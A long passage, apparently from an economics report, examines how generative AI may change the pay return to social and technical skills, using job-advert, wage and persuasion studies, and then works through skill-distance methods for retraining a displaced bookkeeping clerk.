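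In Deming's model, S* is the share of a task's value that is left after two colleagues trade it, and θ is how much people's productivity varies from task to task. For equally able colleagues, a small percentage rise in S* raises pay by that percentage multiplied by the share of tasks that each hands to the other.

The table uses the earlier example of two workers with social skill scores of about 0.82, one of whom takes a course that raises her score to 0.90. Each row after the first changes one thing that AI might affect.

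| Effect of AI | Tasks each worker hands over before the course | What the course adds to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 1, S* = 2/3) | 30% | 3.2% |
| People's strengths differ more (θ = 2) | 40% | 4.1% |
| People's strengths differ less (θ = 0.5) | 9% | 1.4% |
| S* rises by a tenth | 34% | 3.7% |
| Half of the coordination cost disappears | 41% | 1.7% |

If AI takes over routine technical tasks, it may raise θ and make social skill more valuable, as Deming thinks earlier computers did. But AI can also help people with tasks they do badly, so that an engineer can draft a passable contract and a lawyer can write a passable program. They then have less reason to trade tasks with each other, and each gains less from social skill. If AI ended task trading entirely, social skill would no longer bring any return through it.

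How easier coordination changes the value of the course depends on who benefits most. A tool that raised S* by the same proportion for every pair would make the course slightly more valuable. A tool that halved the value colleagues lose in a trade would roughly halve the course's value, because it would already have prevented many of the misunderstandings. The second tool seems closer to software that summarises meetings or explains jargon, since poor communicators have the most to gain from it. With that tool, both workers would still earn about 8 percent more before anyone took a course.

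In all of these cases, the model still predicts that social skill complements specialised technical skill, but not cognitive skill, in log wages. Without AI, raising θ from 1 to 2, as specialised training might, adds 0.9 percentage points to the course's value, but it adds only about 0.2 points once a tool has halved the coordination cost. Social and specialised technical skill could therefore complement each other less even if colleagues traded more.

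The model covers communication between colleagues but not customer-facing work such as selling. If AI does customer-facing work cheaply, employers will probably pay less for people who are good at it. The premium for combining social and technical skills could also fall, at least on Weinberger's account, because a technician who sells badly could leave the selling to software.

### Whether AI makes jobs more social

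PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* offers the most optimistic evidence. It uses more than a billion job adverts and the tasks that O*NET added to its descriptions of occupations between 2022 and 2025. PwC scored each new task from 0 to 1 for how much it relies on empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. The average score was 0.47 in the quarter of occupations where AI is most relevant to the work, and 0.19 in the quarter where it is least relevant.

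The scores measure what the new tasks are like, not how quickly they appear, so they don't support the claim in PwC's summary that exposed jobs are adding such tasks 2.5 times faster. They also cover creativity and hope, which are not social skills. PwC doesn't compare the new tasks with those added before 2022. Long before ChatGPT, new tasks for lawyers, who are among the most exposed, probably relied more on empathy and judgement than new tasks for window cleaners did.

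The report also finds that entry-level adverts in exposed occupations increasingly list skills that used to belong to senior jobs, such as team building and stakeholder management. In the United States, adverts for entry-level jobs that added such skills grew by 35 percent between 2019 and 2025, while adverts for other entry-level jobs in exposed occupations fell by 10 percent. Part of this gap may come from PwC's definition of a new skill, which requires more than ten mentions in an occupation in 2025 and no more than five in 2019. Skills meet this definition more easily in occupations where the number of adverts is growing quickly.

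PwC also reports that advertised pay grew 42 percent faster in jobs where AI does the basic work and leaves the expert work to people. Pay in these jobs rose by 37 percent from 2021 to 2025, compared with 26 percent in jobs where AI does the expert work. But PwC grouped the jobs by expertise and did not estimate a return to social skill. The group with faster pay growth includes air traffic controllers and environmental engineers as well as careers advisers. PwC also has a commercial interest in showing that AI makes workers more valuable, because it sells advice on using AI and tells business leaders in the same report to invest in AI agents.

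In *Complement or substitute*, Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in about 10 million American job adverts from 2018 to 2024. They counted a job as an AI job if its advert listed at least one specialised AI skill, such as deep learning. AI jobs were more likely than others to ask for teamwork or collaboration, even after the researchers controlled for education, experience and industry.

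AI jobs already asked for teamwork more often than other jobs before ChatGPT, so the difference is weak evidence about the effects of generative AI. The evidence on pay is weaker still. The abstract of Mäkelä and colleagues' paper mentions "meaningful wage premiums" for human skills, particularly in management, sales and finance, but they had too few adverts to run the wage regression separately for those occupations. Across all AI jobs, they found a clear premium for only one of seven groups of skills, the one they call resilience. Employers offered about 5 percent more when they asked for it.

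The resilience group includes courage and tenacity, but more than half of its mentions are of "tactfulness", so some of the 5 percent may be a premium for social skill. Because the regression covers only AI jobs, it cannot show whether tact is worth more in them than in other jobs, as it would be if tact complemented AI skills.

### Doing without colleagues

Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, come closer to isolating the effect of generative AI because they follow the same roles over time. They compared roles whose adverts began to mention tools such as ChatGPT with roles whose adverts did not, using 7 million job adverts from 595 American public companies, posted before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Before the launch, adverts for the two kinds of role placed about the same emphasis on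 social skills.

Afterwards, the share of social skills among the skills listed in the AI roles was 0.11 percentage points lower than it would have been if those roles had followed the trend in the others. This difference is 3.4 percent of the average share. The share of cognitive skills did not detectably change.

Employers asked for about as many social skills in these roles as before, but added other skills, mainly in finance, human resources and law. The effect is about the same as adding one budgeting skill to an advert that lists 30 skills, one of them social. That lowers the social share from 3.3 to 3.2 percent, although the job may involve just as much contact with other people.

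The method of counting skills may also explain why these results seem to contradict those of Mäkelä and colleagues. They recorded whether an advert contained any teamwork term, and an advert with a longer list of skills is more likely to include one. So if adverts for AI jobs list more skills of every kind, they could mention teamwork more often even if it makes up a smaller share of the skills listed. Neither measure shows how much social skill the job requires.

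Gulati and colleagues suggest that AI lets employees do administrative work they used to pass to specialists. An engineer might draft a budget with AI instead of asking the finance department. In Deming's model, she would be taking back a task she used to trade, so her social skill would become less valuable to her. The finance specialist would also lose some of the benefit of working with her.

The new skills could instead mean that engineers now work more closely with the finance department and need to understand it. Gulati and colleagues think this is less likely, because the increase was concentrated among non-managers, and managers do more of the coordinating. They also report that the increase was concentrated outside administrative jobs, meaning those in finance, human resources and law. But if the estimates for the groups are independent, the gap in the increase between managers and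 non-managers is only about one and a half times its standard error, and the gap between administrative and other jobs is smaller than its standard error. The self-service explanation is plausible, but these comparisons are weak evidence for it.

The study also treats a role as having adopted AI at every company if any one company mentioned AI in an advert for it. Many of these companies may not have used AI at all, which would probably make the estimated effect too small. The adverts run only to 2024, and companies may have reorganised work more thoroughly since then.

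Gulati and colleagues warn that the wage return to social skill could fall if this pattern spreads. The concern is reasonable, but they have no wage data. Their results are also about the relative demand for each kind of skill, so they do not show whether employers pay more or less for people who have both.

### AI as a persuader

Deming's index of social skill includes persuasion, and AI is already very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat on another topic, and how much further AI moved it.

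| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Their coaching took about eight hours and showed them what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They were slightly more persuasive afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance. A displaced worker starting from a lower level might learn more, but the result gives little reason to expect a short course to close the gap with AI.

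AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In another experiment, participants talked to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction reduced factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

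In a spoken meeting, AI might therefore lose much of its advantage. But even if AI were only as persuasive as people, human persuaders' wages would still suffer if the software cost much less. Relying on rapport also seems to offer little protection. In the experiment, AI still led by about 6 points when human persuaders said they had used stories, shared values or careful listening more than facts.

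Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on giving had disappeared for both after about four and a half months. This fading may not matter to a sales team that only needs the customer to agree long enough to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested. Their experiments also provide little evidence about other social skills. Persuading a stranger to support a policy is different from settling a dispute between colleagues or noticing that a trainee is confused. The return to coordination could rise even if AI lowers the return to persuasion.

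### Customer service

Customer service is a more realistic destination for a displaced worker than professional debating. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer service agents who used generative AI, and Gulati and colleagues cite this work as one of several field studies that consistently found productivity gains. Higher productivity does not necessarily raise pay. If software suggests a tactful reply to every agent, agents who are naturally good with angry callers may lose some of their advantage, and the return to social skill in that job would fall even as average performance improved.

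Employers in the United States seem to want fewer people with customer service skills where AI is spreading. Mäkelä and colleagues extended their data to Britain, Australia and New Zealand and looked at adverts for jobs that did not require AI skills. In the United States, skills that the researchers expected AI to replace appeared less often in adverts from companies, industries and regions with more AI jobs, and customer service accounted for most of the difference. The researchers did not find this pattern in the other three countries. Companies that hire AI specialists may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, so the American result does not prove that AI is the cause.

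*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign of widespread job losses. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

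SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, highlights falling early-career employment in software development and customer service. Software development depends mainly on technical skill and customer service on social skill, so neither kind of skill has reliably protected young workers. However, AI may not be the main cause of the decline. In a note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the researchers explain that the gaps shrink after accounting for education, and that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use.

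It is hard to say what this means for a 50-year-old machinist who moves into customer service. She is the same age as the workers who have kept their jobs, but she has no more experience of the work than a 22-year-old. Her age might help her if employers value maturity, but it won't if they have cut back on beginners because AI can handle simple enquiries.

### What customers and employers will accept

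Employers may continue to reward social skills even where AI performs well, because some people prefer to deal with a person. Patients may want to hear bad news from a person, and a company may want an employee to take responsibility for a large contract. In such cases, wages depend on how much people will pay for human contact as well as on how well the software does the job.

So far there is little evidence that people reject persuasion because it comes from a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own fundraising experiment, participants rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and many real customers would not talk to a chatbot for ten minutes. People also often buy from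 or take advice from someone they already know.

Accuracy may be a better reason for employers to keep people involved. Participants were largely unable to tell which of a persuader's claims were false. A company that is liable for what its software tells customers may therefore need someone with enough technical knowledge to catch mistakes and enough social skill to resolve them with the customer. This could make the combination more valuable. Companies could instead hire a technical checker who never speaks to customers, in which case combining the two skills would add no extra value.

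### Pay since 2022

Recent wage studies cover education and experience more than social skill. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses American data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, an extra year of schooling was worth about 7.5 percent more pay in the most exposed occupations. That return then fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the change in the least exposed group. Over a four-year degree, that is a loss of roughly 2 percent of pay.

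The change in the return to experience depended on how long people had been out of school. In exposed occupations, an extra year of experience became worth about 0.26 points more for people three years out of school, showed no clear change in value at 15 years, and became worth about 0.12 points less at 25 years. The results held when the researchers allowed each occupation to have its own returns to schooling and experience before ChatGPT. They also found no similar change at the start of the pandemic, which makes it less likely that Covid explains the results.

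Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this by separating knowledge people can write down from judgement they acquire through practice. AI readily supplies the first kind, which lowers the return to schooling and makes practical judgement more valuable. Some older workers lose out because part of what they know belongs to the old way of doing the job.

Social skill might be part of that practical judgement. Their examples include a negotiator who learns to read a room and a surgeon who learns to feel when tissue is too tense, but years since leaving school cannot distinguish between these two kinds of judgement. Their prediction of the rise in the early-career return also assumes that written knowledge and practical judgement are complements. The data fit that assumption but do not test whether social and technical skills are complements.

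Starting pay matters more to displaced workers than average pay. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of AI exposure was associated with a 4.9 percent fall in wages and no detectable change in employment. In a separate dataset, starting wages fell by 10.8 percent. If both figures are right, employers have mostly protected the pay of existing staff and offered less to newcomers, including anyone who retrains for an exposed occupation.

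#### The college premium

The pay advantage of American graduates has also shrunk. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimate that it fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026 (their paper is summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*). If these are differences in log pay, as is usual in this research, graduates went from earning about 87 percent more than other workers to about 78 percent more. The economists link 28 percent of the fall to graduates working disproportionately in AI-exposed occupations, where wages grew more slowly. They call this link noncausal, and the blog's author does not think AI is driving the change.

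The college wage premium stopped growing long before ChatGPT, which gives some reason to doubt that generative AI explains its recent fall. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*, it rose from 39 percent in 1980 to 79 percent in 2000, then stagnated for two decades. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) attributes the stagnation mainly to slower growth in technology that favours educated workers. Generative AI may have started the decline, but whatever held the premium back before 2022 could still be doing so.

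The fall suggests that the return to cognitive skill may also be falling, but it does not measure that return directly, because a degree reflects more than reasoning ability. Evidence from China also suggests that AI reduces the advantage of education. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that the wage gain associated with AI exposure is smaller for more-educated workers, and that AI seems to help less-educated workers do tasks they previously could not do. In the most competitive parts of the job market, however, greater exposure was associated with lower pay.

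The falling college premium gives reason to doubt that the old return to social skill will continue. In Kim and Kwon's data, which end in 2013, that return rose mainly among college-educated men, and graduates are now more exposed to AI than other workers. Graduates with strong social skills may have kept their pay advantage while other graduates lost ground, which would raise the return to social skill, or both groups may have lost equally. The recent American estimates of the returns to schooling and college come from a national pay survey that does not measure social skill, so they cannot show which happened.

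## Which occupations a displaced worker can move into

A training agency has to choose a target occupation before it can choose a course. Even if jobs that combine social and technical skills pay well, they help a displaced worker only if the worker can move into one. Agencies and researchers often judge whether a move is feasible by skill distance, a measure of how much the skill requirements of two occupations differ. A reskilling pathway is the sequence of training and job moves that takes a worker from one occupation to another.

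### How to compute a pathway

An analyst starts by describing every occupation as a list of scores, such as O\*NET's ratings of 35 skills, each from 0 to 100 for importance. The distance between occupations x and y is then

d = √( Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)² )

where xₖ and yₖ are the two occupations' scores on skill k, and wₖ is the weight the analyst gives that skill. If all the weights are 1 and two jobs differ by 30 points on one skill and 40 on another, the distance is 50.

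The analyst then drops occupations that require skills too different from the old job's, pay too little or face as much automation as the old job. For those that remain, the largest gaps in the scores suggest what to teach. If no suitable occupation is similar enough, a job with skill requirements in between may serve as a first step.

Many studies measure how similar two occupations are with cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of their skill profiles and ignores the overall level. If one job requires twice as much of every skill as another, the two count as identical, so the measure can make a senior job look as easy to enter as a junior one.

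Skill distance is only weakly related to how displaced workers fare. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a study in which workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable had earnings losses 1 to 4 percent smaller.

### A bookkeeping clerk's options

Suppose a bookkeeping clerk loses her job to software and considers becoming a loan officer, an IT support specialist or a home health aide. The table compares the four occupations on the six skills that matter most for loan officers. The scores for loan officers come from a careers site's page, *Loan Officers*. The other scores come from O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* and *Computer User Support Specialists*, and its entry for home health aides.

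| Skill | Bookkeeping clerk | Loan officer | IT support | Home health aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 56 | 75 | 75 | 69 |
| Speaking | 53 | 75 | 75 | 53 |
| Reading comprehension | 56 | 72 | 75 | 56 |
| Judgement and decision making | 44 | 72 | 56 | 50 |
| Critical thinking | 56 | 69 | 69 | 60 |
| Writing | 53 | 60 | 63 | 53 |
| Distance from bookkeeping clerk | – | 46 | 40 | 15 |

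To work as a loan officer, she would mainly need better judgement, followed by better speaking and listening. O\*NET OnLine's *Loan Officers* ranks both mathematics and social perceptiveness below writing, so her mathematics score of 60 is probably high enough, and her gap in social perceptiveness is probably no more than about 15 points.

IT support requires technical skills that bookkeeping hardly uses. It scores 50 points higher on troubleshooting and 44 points higher on both operating equipment and quality control analysis. In 2023, 94.8 percent of IT support workers also needed more than basic people skills, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer user support specialists*. Of the three jobs, IT support comes closest to combining social and technical skills.

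To become a home health aide, the clerk would mostly need social skills. She is 25 points short on instructing, 22 on persuasion, and 19 each on social perceptiveness and service orientation.

#### Giving social skills more weight

With all 35 skills weighted equally, home care is again much closer to bookkeeping than IT support is. The table shows the distances when the four skills in Deming's index of social skill intensity (coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness) count for more than the other 31.

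| Weight on each of the four social skills | Distance to IT support | Distance to home care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 73 |
| 5 | 136 | 99 |
| 10 | 140 | 124 |
| 20 | 147 | 162 |

The order changes only when each social skill counts about 15 times as much as any non-social skill. Giving listening and speaking more weight would not change the order of loan officers and IT support in the six-skill comparison, because the two jobs have the same scores on both skills.

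Giving social skills extra weight also moves home care further from the clerk's job, the opposite of what an agency might intend, because the formula counts a social requirement the clerk doesn't meet as an obstacle. An agency that wants to favour social jobs because they pay well should do so when it compares wages.

#### Applying the other tests

Home care is close enough to a displaced worker's old job to be a realistic move, and its risk of automation is probably low. CareerFitter's *Home health aides and personal care aides* reports an AI exposure score of 0.08 for these aides, compared with 0.36 for the median occupation. But care work tends to pay badly, so the wage may well be too low for home care to be a suitable move.

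Loan officers earned a median of $74,180 in 2024, according to O\*NET OnLine. The median for bookkeeping clerks was $50,670 in May 2025, according to the *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks Career Guide*. Most jobs in the same preparation category as loan officers require a bachelor's degree, but only 12 percent of those surveyed about bookkeeping said a new hire needs one. A clerk without a degree might therefore need years of study to become a loan officer.

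IT support requires about as much preparation as bookkeeping, but official projections reproduced by Singulariki, a careers website, show employment in the occupation falling by 3.7 percent between 2024 and 2034. Departing workers would still leave about 40,800 openings a year, so the decline is a reason for caution but doesn't rule out IT support. None of the three occupations easily passes every test.

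### Why a short distance can mislead

O\*NET's list of 35 skills covers some kinds of work in more detail than others. Eleven of the skills are technical, and they account for about two-thirds of the squared distance between bookkeeping and IT support. Accounting is not on the list, so what the clerk does best barely affects the distances. O\*NET rates it separately, as a kind of knowledge. Economics and accounting scores 59 for bookkeeping and 27 for home care, and it is the second most important kind of knowledge for loan officers. Loan officer, the job that would use most of what she knows, is therefore the furthest from bookkeeping in the six-skill comparison.

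The skill scores also leave out physical demands. O\*NET rates trunk strength at 19 for bookkeeping clerks and 47 for home health aides. A clerk with a bad back may be unable to do the job with the most similar skill scores.

Distance is also the same in both directions, though one direction is usually harder than the other. If we count only the skills in which the destination demands more, the distance from bookkeeping to IT support is 130, and the distance back is 30. An IT specialist who wanted to become a bookkeeper would mainly need more mathematics, plus accounting, which the scores don't cover.

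Pay also seems to depend on whether a worker moves to a more or less demanding job. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Neffke and co-authors, who found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. Part of this difference is probably selection, because people who move up may be more able to begin with. Even so, an agency that always picks the shortest move could steer people into jobs that permanently lower their pay.

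The skill ratings can also be old. My Next Move's *Data sources for Loan Interviewers & Clerks* dates that occupation's ratings to 2017, although they appear in O\*NET's 30.1 release from 2025. If generative AI has since changed what loan clerks do, the ratings don't reflect it.

### Two clusters of skills

*Unpacking the Polarization of Workplace Skills* (Alabdulkareem et al., 2018) linked skills that the same American occupations tend to need and found two clusters, one of social and cognitive skills and one of sensory and physical skills. Workers seldom moved between jobs that rely on different clusters. Bookkeeping clerks already use mostly social and cognitive skills, but a machinist who wants an office job would have to move from the sensory and physical cluster to the social and cognitive one.

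*China's First Workforce Skill Taxonomy* (2020) found the same division in Chinese data. Managers, whose skills are mostly socio-cognitive, earned about 132,000 yuan a year, while manufacturing workers earned about 51,000. Business and service workers earned slightly less than manufacturing workers, and the study also places them in the sensory-physical group. A factory worker who moves into a service job may therefore deal with more people without joining the better-paid socio-cognitive group.

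The division is not absolute. In the Chinese data, 40 of a farmer's 71 skills are sensory-physical, and the other 31 include systems evaluation. The number of clusters also depends on how finely researchers divide skills. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (2026) used 16,753 skills from the LinkedIn profiles of about 2.4 million American workers and found 12 groups with many links between them. But people choose what to list on LinkedIn, and machinists probably use it less than managers do.

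*Longitudinal Complex Dynamics of Labour Markets Reveal Increasing Polarisation* (2022) argues that the gap between physical and cognitive jobs has widened. It labels each occupation as one or the other and measures the extent to which similar occupations share a label. The labels come from a classifier trained on 2018 data, which may misjudge older jobs. The study also relies on how similar jobs are, so workers may move between dissimilar jobs more or less often than it implies.

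Clusters show which skills employers want together. They do not show that a worker from one side cannot learn the other's skills.

### Skills that build on other skills

Skill distance doesn't show what to learn first. In *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2023 preprint, published in 2025 as *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*), Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues try to infer an order from what occupations require. They divide 120 skills, abilities and kinds of knowledge into three groups: general ones that most jobs need, such as oral expression and critical thinking; specific ones that few jobs need, such as programming; and those in between.

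Hosseinioun and colleagues compare two conditional probabilities to decide whether one skill depends on another. Suppose that out of 100 occupations, 60 need mathematics, 10 need programming and 9 need both. Then 90 percent of the occupations that need programming also need mathematics, but only 15 percent of those that need mathematics also need programming. The researchers would infer that programming depends on mathematics. By the same method, they infer that negotiation depends on oral expression.

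The direction of the arrow is weaker evidence than it looks. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(A | B) / p(B | A) = p(A) / p(B)

so the comparison always makes the rarer skill depend on the commoner one. If mathematics and programming were unrelated, about 6 occupations would need both, and the two figures would be 60 and 10 percent. The ratio is still six to one. The preprint's explanation of the method treats unrelated skills as having equal conditional probabilities, which is true only if they are equally common. The real evidence of a link is that 9 occupations need both when chance would produce 6. Hosseinioun and colleagues do filter the links statistically, but that shows which skills go together, not which one people learn first. They acknowledge that the pattern could come from how people learn or from how employers organise seniority.

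Some specialised skills do not fit this nested structure, in which specialised skills appear mainly alongside general ones. The researchers tested each skill by reassigning it to random occupations 5,000 times and checking whether the real pattern was more nested than the random ones. Programming and negotiation made the pattern more nested, while repairing made it less nested. A machinist could therefore probably learn to repair another kind of machine without first taking a communication course, but might need stronger speaking skills to benefit much from a course in negotiation.

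#### Whether general skills come first

Occupations that need more nested skills pay better, but this premium almost disappears when Hosseinioun and colleagues control for general skills. Occupations that need more unnested skills pay less overall, but they pay more than occupations with similar general skill requirements. Repair jobs seem to pay less because they require less general skill, not because employers don't value repair skills.

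Hosseinioun and colleagues conclude that the wage return to nested skills, the specialised skills that build on general ones, depends on also having general skills. Their wage comparison doesn't establish this, because controlling for general skills shows only that well-paid specialised jobs also require them. Testing whether each kind of skill raises the return to the other would require an interaction term. The patterns also persisted when the researchers removed social skills from the analysis, so the findings are not specifically about combining social and technical skills.

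Across more than 20 million résumés, job requirements for general skills rose faster than those for nested skills, which build on general ones, over people's first few job moves. After that, both kept rising at about the same rate. For a bookkeeping clerk, this favours practising explanations to customers while she learns troubleshooting, rather than taking a long communication course first. However, résumés record the jobs people held, so they don't show which order of teaching works better.

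Language is the clearest example of a general skill worth teaching first. Hosseinioun and colleagues found that Hispanic workers who had recently moved to the United States were especially far behind in specialised skills that depend on language. They suggest that such workers may instead build up unnested skills, which depend less on general ones, and become trapped in lower-paid work. For these workers, an English course could open up more jobs than another technical certificate.

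The evidence on age is less encouraging. The skill requirements of workers' jobs rose steeply until about age 30 and then mostly levelled off, and workers' skill profiles settled within about five job moves. A displaced 50-year-old would be making a much larger change than most people make at that age.

### How quickly skills change

A gap of 20 points matters less if a worker can close it on the job. Lise and Postel-Vinay (2020), in *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, estimate how skills grow with use and fade without it. They combine O\*NET data on job requirements with the career histories of Americans in the 1979 survey that Deming used. They find that workers gain and lose manual skills quickly and cognitive skills much more slowly, while interpersonal skills barely change over a working life.

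How quickly a worker can close a skill gap could easily matter more than how large it is at the start. In a hypothetical example, a clerk starts 20 points short of the skill level a job requires. If the gap halves every two years, as it might for a manual skill, she is less than 4 points short after five years. If it halves every 20 years, as it might for a social skill, she is still about 17 points short.

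On these estimates, agencies should look for jobs that use the social skills a worker already has, because she is unlikely to gain many more on the job. A machinist who has spent years calming disputes on the shop floor may be closer to a supervisor's job than her occupation's scores suggest.

Lise and Postel-Vinay infer changes in skill from people's pay and job moves, not from repeated tests of the same people. If employers are slow to notice that someone has become better with people, her pay will not reflect it, and the skill will appear fixed. The estimates also don't cover deliberate teaching. Training trials are a better test of whether a course can improve social skills when ordinary experience does not.

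### The cost of a bad match

Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch*, measure the gap between the skills an occupation requires and a worker's abilities for learning those skills. They find that a bad match slows wage growth in the current job and lowers pay in later occupations, because the worker has learned less. Moving from the worst-matched tenth of workers to the best-matched tenth can make wages 11 percent higher for the rest of a career. At the bookkeeping clerk's median wage, that is about $5,600 a year. Few workers will move that far, so most would gain much less.

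These results weaken the case for always choosing a nearby occupation. Skill distance is measured from the old job, which may have suited the worker badly. A bookkeeper of 20 years who learns technical things easily could do better in IT support than the distance of 133 implies. Her occupation's ratings can't show that aptitude, but an agency could test for it at little cost compared with a six-month course.

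Taking the first available job is also risky because it may be a bad match. If the job teaches a displaced worker little that she can use elsewhere, it may leave her worse placed for her next move. But a long search uses up savings, and many displaced workers have little saved.

### Who can adapt to displacement by AI

Manning and Aguirre's index rates 356 American occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. It gives equal weight to the transferability of workers' skills, their savings, the density of the labour markets where they live and the share of them aged 55 or over. A larger share of older workers lowers an occupation's score.

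An occupation's transferability is its average cosine similarity to the other occupations, weighted toward those that are large or expected to grow. Suppose there are only two destinations, neither of them growing. One has 90,000 jobs and a similarity of 0.9, and the other has 10,000 jobs and a similarity of 0.5. Transferability is 0.86. The formula does not include pay, so a clerk whose skills resemble those of a large, badly paid occupation would score well.

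Workers who are more exposed to AI tend to have more capacity to adapt (the correlation is 0.50). Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in the lowest quarter for this capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Payroll clerks, whose work resembles bookkeeping, rank at the 15th percentile for capacity to adapt.

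The advantage of workers exposed to AI has more to do with savings than with skills, since exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with skill transferability. A software developer can afford to wait for a good offer even if her skills don't transfer especially well. For clerical workers, income support during the job search may therefore matter as much as the choice of retraining course.

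The index describes the average worker in an occupation, so it can't identify which payroll clerks need help. Manning and Aguirre also warn that evidence from past displacement may not apply if AI changes the whole economy. For example, if many clerical workers retrained for child care at once, they could make it harder for each other to find work.

### What past moves leave out

Data on job changes show which moves people have managed to make, so they seem to be a more realistic guide than skill scores, but they don't show why a move is rare. If few bookkeeping clerks become loan officers, the work may be too difficult, clerks may not want it, or something else may stop them. For instance, O\*NET lists state licences for loan officers and home health aides, and a clerk with all the skills for either job could still be unable to start without one.

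Location and age also limit displaced workers' options. Manning and Aguirre cite Swedish evidence that displaced workers lose considerably more in sparsely populated areas, even after accounting for differences between the workers and their former employers. They also report that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Older workers retrain and relocate less often, but this doesn't show how much of the gap in re-employment is due to their own choices and how much to employers' reluctance to hire them.

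Workers who avoid an occupation because of its hours can appear to lack the skills for it. Women tend to be in jobs that require fewer nested skills, and Hosseinioun and colleagues found that this link shrinks by more than a third when they control for irregular hours and overtime. A mother who turns down a job with unpredictable shifts may be able to do the work. Identity may matter too, since a machinist who has always thought of himself as a tradesman may refuse care work even if he would do it well.

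Records of past moves also include only the people whom employers hired. They may have had a relevant degree, a friend at the firm or a confident manner, none of which appears in an occupation's skill scores. Before paying for a course, an agency could ask local lenders and IT firms whether they would interview a former bookkeeping clerk who had completed it.

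## What happens when adults are trained in both kinds of skill

Wage data describe people who picked up their skills over a lifetime, mostly by choice. A training agency needs to know what happens when it teaches those skills to adults. Randomised trials provide the best evidence because people are assigned to courses by chance, not according to their ambition. Several trials have tested courses in social skills, usually called "soft skills", a broader term that also includes punctuality, self-esteem and time management. These trials provide much more evidence on whether such courses work than on whether social and technical training are worth more together.

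### The four-group test

A clean test of complementarity would randomly assign applicants to a technical course, a social course, both or neither. The table shows hypothetical average monthly pay a year later.

| | No social course | Social course | Gain from the social course |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technical course | $2,000 | $2,060 | $60 |
| Technical course | $2,200 | $2,300 | $100 |

The social course adds $40 more for people who also took the technical course than for people who didn't. This difference is the experimental counterpart of the interaction coefficient. The social course's gain is 4.5 percent for people who took the technical course and 3.0 percent for those who didn't, so the courses in this example are complements in percentages as well as in dollars.

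The $40 interaction is hard to measure because its estimate combines the random error in four averages. If monthly pay has a standard deviation of $800, the trial needs 6,400 people in each group, or 25,600 in all, to get a standard error of $20. Measuring the technical course's $200 gain with the same relative precision requires only 128 people in each of two groups. Even a trial the size of an Israeli one with 6,151 jobseekers would be too small to detect a $40 interaction reliably.

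People who take both courses also spend twice as long in class. An agency that can fund six months of training may care more about whether splitting that time between the two skills raises pay more than spending it all on one. Splitting can do so even if the skills don't reinforce each other, because people may learn most in the first weeks of any course. Suppose a full course in either skill raises pay by 10 percent and half a course raises it by 7 percent. Two half-courses would then add 14 percent, compared with 10 percent for one full course.

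### Trials that vary the mix

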